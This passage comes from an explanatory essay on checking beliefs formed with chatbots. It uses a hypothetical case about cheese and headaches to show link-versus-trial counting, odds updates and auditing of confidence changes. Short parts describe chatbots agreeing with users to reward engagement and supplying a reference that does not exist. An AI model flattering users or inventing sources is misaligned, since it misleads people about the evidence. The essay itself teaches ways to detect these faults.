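| 2 | Asks what could cause headaches like hers, and how good the evidence is for each cause | Wine, poor sleep, skipped meals, cheese. Three links about cheese. |
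| 3 | Asks for evidence that cheese doesn't trigger headaches, then in another new chat for evidence that it does | Five more links |
| 4 | Asks for every controlled trial of cheese and headaches, whatever it found | Three more links |
| 5 | Opens all 11 links | Six separate trials, and one reference that doesn't exist |
| 6 | Counts the trials and revises | Two found a link and four didn't. New probability: 40%. |
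| 7 | Lists what she looked for and couldn't find | No trial that separated cheese from the wine people drink with it. No trial of people who already suspected cheese. |

Ruth asks the third question in both directions so that she searches equally hard for evidence on each side. If she asked only for evidence against cheese, she would replace one biased sample with another.

The fifth step makes the largest difference. Six of the 11 links supported her theory and five opposed it. But four of the six supporting links led to the same trial: the paper, a press release about it and two blog posts. Another led to a second trial, and the last led to none. The five opposing links led to four trials, because two of them led to the same one.

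Her starting belief of 60% is odds of 1.5. If she had counted links, the surplus of one in favour would have raised her odds to 2.25, or 69%. Counting trials gives a surplus of two against, which lowers her odds to 1.5/1.5², or 0.67, a belief of 40%. Even counting trials may overstate the evidence if the same laboratory ran three of the four negative trials with the same unusual cheese. Those three could share a flaw, so she should give them less weight than three unrelated trials.

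The value of 1.5 is an assumption, so Ruth can test how much her result depends on it by trying other values. If each trial counts 1.2 to 1, she ends up at 51%, and if each counts 2 to 1, at 27%. Her confidence should fall in every case, but she has no reason to settle on exactly 40%.

The last entry in the log keeps her from treating a failed search as evidence that cheese has no effect. If nobody has run a trial that separated cheese from wine, she can learn little about cheese from not finding one. She can test it at home by eating the cheese on evenings without wine and noting what happens.

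### What this costs

Opening 11 links at five minutes each takes nearly an hour, which is a lot of work to decide whether to skip the cheese board when Ruth could easily try skipping it for a month. The full procedure makes more sense when a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse, or when she plans to tell other people what to do. For small questions, a neutral prompt and one opened source may be enough.

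Suspicion can also lead Ruth to reject correct advice. A chatbot may agree with her because she is right, and if she discounts all agreement, she will be less accurate in those cases. Asking the opposite question carries the same risk. It can produce a dozen clever objections to a well-founded belief, and someone who feels obliged to give each one some weight could wrongly abandon it. Counting independent sources limits this risk, since an objection without evidence adds nothing to the count.

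People may also dislike being challenged, as the cognitive-forcing study and Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest. But Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that people won't necessarily resent moderate disagreement when they want help with a decision. Neutral questions may avoid much of the problem because they give the chatbot no stated view to contradict.

If companies build these steps into their products, users won't have to remember them but will lose some control. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change a user's meaning, and that replies might become less empathetic when someone needs emotional support. Germani and Spitale favour optional modes, such as a button that makes the chatbot compare viewpoints. They also argue that teaching people to write better prompts isn't enough while companies keep rewarding engagement and agreement.

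### Auditing the record

Now suppose Ruth was 60% sure when she began (this figure is invented too), but skipped the procedure and went straight to her leading question. The forum's moderator asks to see her chats before recommending her post to other members.

| Chat | Ruth's question | Confidence afterwards | New independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why does aged cheese give me headaches? | 70% | One, which found a link |
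| 2 | Which compound in the cheese is to blame? | 80% | None |
| 3 | Which other foods contain the compound that causes my headaches? | 88% | None |

The first rise is about right, since one trial with a ratio of 1.5 raises 60% to 69%. No new trial supports the later rises. Going from 60% to 88% means multiplying the odds by about 4.9, which would take roughly four independent trials that all found a link, and Ruth has only one. Each of her questions also takes more for granted than the last, and none of them could have turned up evidence against the link.

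The moderator should also check whether Ruth opened only the links that suited her, cited the chatbot's earlier replies as if they were sources, or counted approval from the same chatbot or a similar one as new evidence. A change in what would count against the belief is harder to notice, for example if "more headaches after cheese" became "more headaches within three days of cheese" after a week that didn't fit the theory.

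None of this proves that a loop raised Ruth's confidence. She might have noticed a serious flaw in the main trial that counts against her theory about cheese, which would be a good reason for more confidence even without a new source, or she might have had two more headaches after eating cheese without wine. The moderator can accept the increase as justified if Ruth recorded her reason at the time and someone who doesn't share her theory finds it convincing.

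The moderator could also ask a person who doesn't know Ruth's view to search a medical database for trials of food and headaches. If the search turns up four independent trials and all of them found a link, 88% is a reasonable belief, however Ruth arrived at it. If it turns up the six trials in the first log, her confidence should be about 40%.

The careful log needs an audit as well. Ruth's confidence in the cheese theory fell, but she could have been so worried about bias that she searched harder for reasons to drop it than for reasons to keep it. The moderator would check that she wrote down the 60% and the 1.5 before she saw any trials, and that she questioned the methods of the four negative trials as closely as those of the two positive ones.
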